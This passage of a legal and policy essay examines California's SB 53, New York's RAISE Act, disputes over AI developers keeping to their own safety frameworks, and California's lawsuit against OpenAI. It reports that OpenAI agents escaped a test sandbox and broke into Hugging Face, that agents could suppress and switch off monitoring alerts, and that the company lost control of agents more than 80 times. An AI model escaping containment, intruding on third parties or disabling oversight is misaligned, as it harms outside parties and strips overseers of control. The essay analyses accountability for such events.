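The developers' voluntary promises influenced what the law requires, though they did not prevent it. The legislature noted in the Act that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently enough. It then required large developers to have a framework but set no standard for how strict it must be. Lawmakers might have written more demanding rules if the companies had promised nothing. However, trade groups lobbied against SB 53, although Anthropic supported it, and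 Newsom had already vetoed a stronger bill, so the companies' safety claims may have had little to do with the result.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act is now very similar to California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment cut the maximum fines by 90%. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million.

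| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine for a later violation | $1 million | $3 million |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours |

New York is also creating an office in its Department of Financial Services that will evaluate large developers and can write further rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* notes that members of the public can't sue under the Act, so enforcement depends on the state.

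The ban on false statements also changed. The National Law Review describes an earlier version that prohibited developers from "knowingly" making false or materially misleading statements or omissions in documents they produced under the Act. The current ban, as summarised in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), is not limited to those documents and does not mention knowledge or omissions. It could therefore cover a chief executive's interview as well as a system card, and leaving out an important fact could still make a statement misleading.

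### Did OpenAI follow its own framework?

The first dispute under SB 53 began within weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which it said was its first to reach the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in its safety framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking the law (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). The group said that the framework required special safeguards at that level against a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI did not seem to have put them in place.

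OpenAI replied that its framework's wording was "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it had clarified this in the safety report published with GPT-5.3-Codex. It believed the model lacked that ability, and said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, did not find the wording ambiguous. He thought OpenAI should have admitted that it had not followed its framework, or changed the framework before the release. SB 53 makes such changes fairly easy, since a developer can revise its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

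Even if OpenAI's reading was right, its evidence was indirect. The company said it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently for long periods, so it relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already topped international benchmarks for completing tasks independently. OpenAI was in effect claiming that its model lacked an ability the company did not know how to measure well. To its credit, it explained its interpretation in the safety report, which allowed outsiders to object.

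If the ambiguity led OpenAI to misread its framework sincerely and reasonably, its statement that it had complied would be exempt from the law's ban on misleading statements. But failing to follow the framework is a separate violation with no good-faith exemption, so on that point OpenAI would need to persuade a court that its reading was correct. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating, and no court has publicly settled the dispute.

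### Do enforceable promises become vaguer?

A company that can be fined for breaking its safety framework has a reason to promise less in it. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project's newsletter, argues that Anthropic has done this. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. The framework defines levels of risk but does not commit the company to particular safeguards at each level. Anthropic kept its more detailed commitments in a separate, voluntary policy, and two months later it removed that policy's promise to pause.

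SB 53 still applies in part to the voluntary policy, because it bans misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, wherever the developer makes them. If Anthropic claimed there to have a safeguard that did not exist, the attorney general could sue. But the company would not violate SB 53 merely by abandoning a safeguard it had promised only in the voluntary policy.

Companies have good reason to fear precise wording in safety statements. In August 2025 xAI said it would not release a model that gave dishonest answers more than half the time on one honesty test. A week later it released a coding model that had given dishonest answers 71.9% of the time on that test, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. Outsiders could spot the problem immediately because xAI had named a test and a number.

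Google's promise was harder to check because the company had committed to new safety tests whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance" but had not defined that phrase. In February 2026 it released an update that scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that its tests of the older model still applied, and later that it had done additional ones. Even with such a large improvement, it was difficult to prove that Google had broken its promise.

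However, SB 53 can't be the main cause of this vagueness. Stelling and colleagues found many undefined terms in the frameworks they scored before the law took effect. OpenAI published the wording it later called ambiguous in April 2025, months before Newsom signed the bill. The best evidence that enforcement makes promises vaguer comes from only one company, Anthropic, which wrote a thinner document for the law.

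Precise promises can also encourage premature claims. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to those capabilities could have forced the company to slow down. He did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. But a law that held companies to such promises would increase the pressure unless someone else did the testing.

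Gallagher therefore wants an independent body to write minimum standards, much as a non-profit board writes American accounting rules under a federal regulator's supervision. She also reports Dean Ball's opposing view that SB 53's lack of detailed requirements may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for lawmakers to know which standards are best. An expert body could update its standards faster than a legislature, but it would need people who understand frontier models and do not depend on the companies that build them.

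### California's case against OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. By early December no court had ruled on the state's allegations.

The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* focuses on OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly and that it tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from escaping and causing damage. The state calls both statements misleading. It alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and kept running tests despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate. It also alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had already escaped.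 According to the complaint, the company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

Whether OpenAI ignored signs or missed them could matter a great deal. If it ignored them, it may have known its assurances were false. If it missed them, it may have believed what it said, but its monitoring was probably less robust than it had claimed. In either case, the assurances would have been premature if OpenAI lacked good evidence for them at the time. A court deciding this would need the date of each statement and the results of any tests OpenAI had run on its monitoring and isolation by then.

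The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information about other incidents. It says the company admitted to losing control of its agents over 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint contrasts this with 27 incidents OpenAI had disclosed publicly. The state says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents and answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

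If the figures are right, the public had a very incomplete picture. But they don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were, and OpenAI may have thought some too minor to announce. They also don't show that the company left the incidents undisclosed to protect its earlier assurances. It could have been worried about security, still investigating, or trying to limit its liability. The state had served a subpoena on 30 September, less than seven weeks before it sued.

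Both OpenAI and the state can cite the company's own disclosures in their favor. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying the state seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He described an "extensive and transparent effort" since the attack, including detailed technical reports, independent reports and stronger safeguards. The state uses some of OpenAI's publications as evidence against it, citing an October report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off, and a later research report that more capable models are harder to supervise.

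Xinhua reports that OpenAI said the July incident had not affected customer data, while Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets. The two statements are compatible if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only the first might think that no company's customer data had been affected.

### Why the state used older laws

The complaint's front page names California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Its fraud provision covers statements likely to deceive the public, so the state does not have to prove that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone. The public nuisance law covers conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a large number of people.

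SB 53 might have been difficult to use. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, developers must report an incident to the state only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, even if nobody gets hurt. Whether OpenAI's test was excluded is debatable, because the law excludes only tests designed to provoke such deception and OpenAI was testing how good its models were at hacking. Still, the state would have to show that the incident revealed a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which the Unfair Competition Law does not require.

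The state's choice also affects the possible fines. The Unfair Competition Law caps fines at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but a court may find many violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. If it instead counted one misleading statement for each of a million Californian users, they would owe $5 billion. In New Mexico's second case against Meta, for example, the jury counted some statements roughly once for every resident of the state. California is also asking the court to make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations and change how it tests its models.

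The two legal claims could help separate the effect of OpenAI's assurances from the effect of the attack. The deception claim depends on what OpenAI said, but the nuisance claim is about dangerous conduct, so the state could pursue it even if the company had never said anything about safety. If the court imposes a separate penalty for each claim, the deception penalty will roughly show how much the statements cost OpenAI. A settlement for a single sum would not show this, and the states' case against Meta ended in a settlement within eight days of the trial's start.

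*California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) notes that Florida's attorney general had already sued OpenAI in June, alleging that it released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. That accusation is even closer than California's to the idea of a premature claim, because it is about what OpenAI knew at the time.

### Does punishment produce candour or silence?

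A company can avoid making false statements by saying less. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, points out that the law's ban on such statements gives AI companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. A researcher who wants to describe a worrying result in an interview may have to ask a lawyer first.

SB 53 limits how much large developers can withhold about the risks of their models. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent of outsiders' involvement. They must also describe and justify any redactions. But the law lets companies choose their own tests, including less revealing ones.

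Cahoy identified this problem in medicine. Product liability law punishes companies for concealing dangers they know about, but it rarely makes them look for new ones. In 1999 a California appeals court held that a manufacturer had no independent duty to carry out long-term tests. A drug company that fears lawsuits can therefore seek approval for a narrower use, avoid analysing reports of side effects, or skip a voluntary trial. Cahoy inferred this from the companies' incentives and did not measure how many trials they had abandoned.

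Legal pressure can still make companies disclose information they already have. In 2004 New York sued GlaxoSmithKline, alleging that it had concealed unfavourable studies of an antidepressant in children. The company settled and agreed to disclose far more of its trials, and several other companies announced that they would publish results too. Leading medical journals achieved something similar without legal action. After they refused to consider trials that researchers had not registered beforehand, registrations on the main American government website rose by 73%. Registration makes it harder to hide a bad result, because outsiders already know that the trial exists. Regulators could ask AI developers to register their most important safety tests in the same way, before anyone knows the results.

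The best evidence on how companies respond to the publication of bad news comes from medical devices. Manufacturers must report deaths, injuries and malfunctions to the FDA, which normally publishes the reports. But for about 20 years it let makers of certain devices send summaries to a second database, which it kept from the public. Even a former deputy head of the agency did not know about the database. Sales staff could ignore these reports and make their devices seem safer than they were. In 2019, after journalists revealed the database, the FDA closed it and released 6 million reports covering 102 types of device.

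*Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* (Cunningham and Kao, 2025) compared these types of device with others before and after the release. Applications to sell new devices fell by 19% in the affected markets, relative to the rest. The timing suggests that fear of having to report problems publicly was not the main reason. The FDA began withdrawing permission to use the hidden database in 2017, so most of the decline should have come then if that fear had been the main cause. The decline was much larger after the FDA published the old reports in 2019, when companies could read about their competitors' problems for the first time.

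Exposure did affect some companies. Companies with their own reports in the hidden database cut back after 2017, when they began losing the ability to hide new ones. Established companies moved some of their research to markets that had received less scrutiny. Newcomers, however, introduced devices that were more novel and apparently safer. Cunningham and Kao judged safety partly by the share of related patents that concerned safety, an indirect measure that does not show that fewer patients were harmed.

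*Negative Product Disclosure and Innovation* counts new products rather than the problems that manufacturers looked for or reported, so it can't show whether companies became more candid or directly test Cahoy's prediction. A fall in applications may have been good for patients if companies abandoned devices they now knew to be dangerous. Device makers also had a legal duty to report problems both before and after the release, which mainly changed who could read the reports. AI developers have much more freedom to decide what to look for and what counts as a problem.

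The study does suggest a weakness in SB 53. Companies send their incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law exempts these reports from public records requests. From 2027 the office must publish a yearly summary without naming the companies. Some secrecy is justified, since a detailed account of how an AI system escaped could help others copy it. But much of the response in the device market came from companies learning about one another's failures. If the yearly summaries are too vague to learn from, AI developers may repeat mistakes that their competitors have already reported.

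Lawsuits seem to have a more limited effect on innovation than companies often fear. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2024) also studied medical devices and found that litigation appears to lead companies to develop safer ones. In a summary of the research, they say the negative effect on innovation is temporary and confined to the kinds of product in the lawsuits. However, a few AI companies make very similar products, so a large case against one of them could affect the whole industry.

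The case against OpenAI could lead other developers to disclose either less or more about their safety failures. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers that had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, according to KQED. Others may have had similar failures and not disclosed them. If they see the state using OpenAI's published reports against the company, they may publish less. But the state also accuses OpenAI of disclosing only some of its incidents, so they could equally conclude that full disclosure is safer than partial disclosure. Their response depends largely on whether the court treats the published reports as a reason for leniency or only as proof against the company.

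### Protecting prompt corrections

SB 53 does little to encourage a company to correct itself. The good-faith exemption protects a statement that was reasonable when the company made it, but the law does not specify what the company must do if it later learns the statement was wrong. Repeating the statement would clearly be risky, and leaving it on a website might be too. A company may amend an incident report if it learns more, but the law provides no benefit for doing so. The fine depends on the severity of the violation, so a court could reduce it for a company that came forward, but the company could not count on this.

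Cahoy's proposal would give more specific protection. If a drug company voluntarily studied a drug after its approval, registered the study and reported all the outcomes, patients could not use the study as evidence in certain lawsuits filed afterwards. Courts would also presume that the company had not known about the problem before the study ended, unless someone proved otherwise. The protection would cover only the company's own studies, which would give the company a reason to find a fault before anyone else did.

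A version for AI could prevent a prompt correction from being used as evidence that the original statement was misleading. As in the theory section's penalty example, this would lower the legal risk of correcting a claim without lowering the legal risk of hiding a fault. The protection should not cover statements that the company knew were false, and the state should still be able to prove its case with other evidence. The deadline for corrections should also be short, because a rule that rewarded late ones would encourage companies to wait. Tesla, for example, avoided a suspension by giving up a product name almost five years after the disputed advertisements began.

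Cahoy admits that his rule would block some valid lawsuits and might tempt companies to manipulate their research. Companies would also still lose sales after bad news. An AI developer could abuse similar protection by publishing a vague correction whenever it expected a lawsuit. To qualify, a correction should therefore identify the original claim, state what was wrong with it, and give the date the company found out.

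Such a rule would have only partly protected OpenAI. It would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because Hugging Face discovered the intrusion first. It might have covered the October report that agents could switch off monitoring, if OpenAI found the problem itself and reported it quickly. The state would then have needed other evidence, such as internal documents or employees' testimony, to show that the company's assurances about monitoring were misleading.

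SB 53 makes that kind of evidence somewhat easier to get. Frontier developers may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks if they report serious dangers or violations to the attorney general. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports. A company that expects its staff to expose a false claim has more reason to correct it first. But the protection does not cover contractors or most other employees, including many who might notice that a public statement does not match what they see at work.
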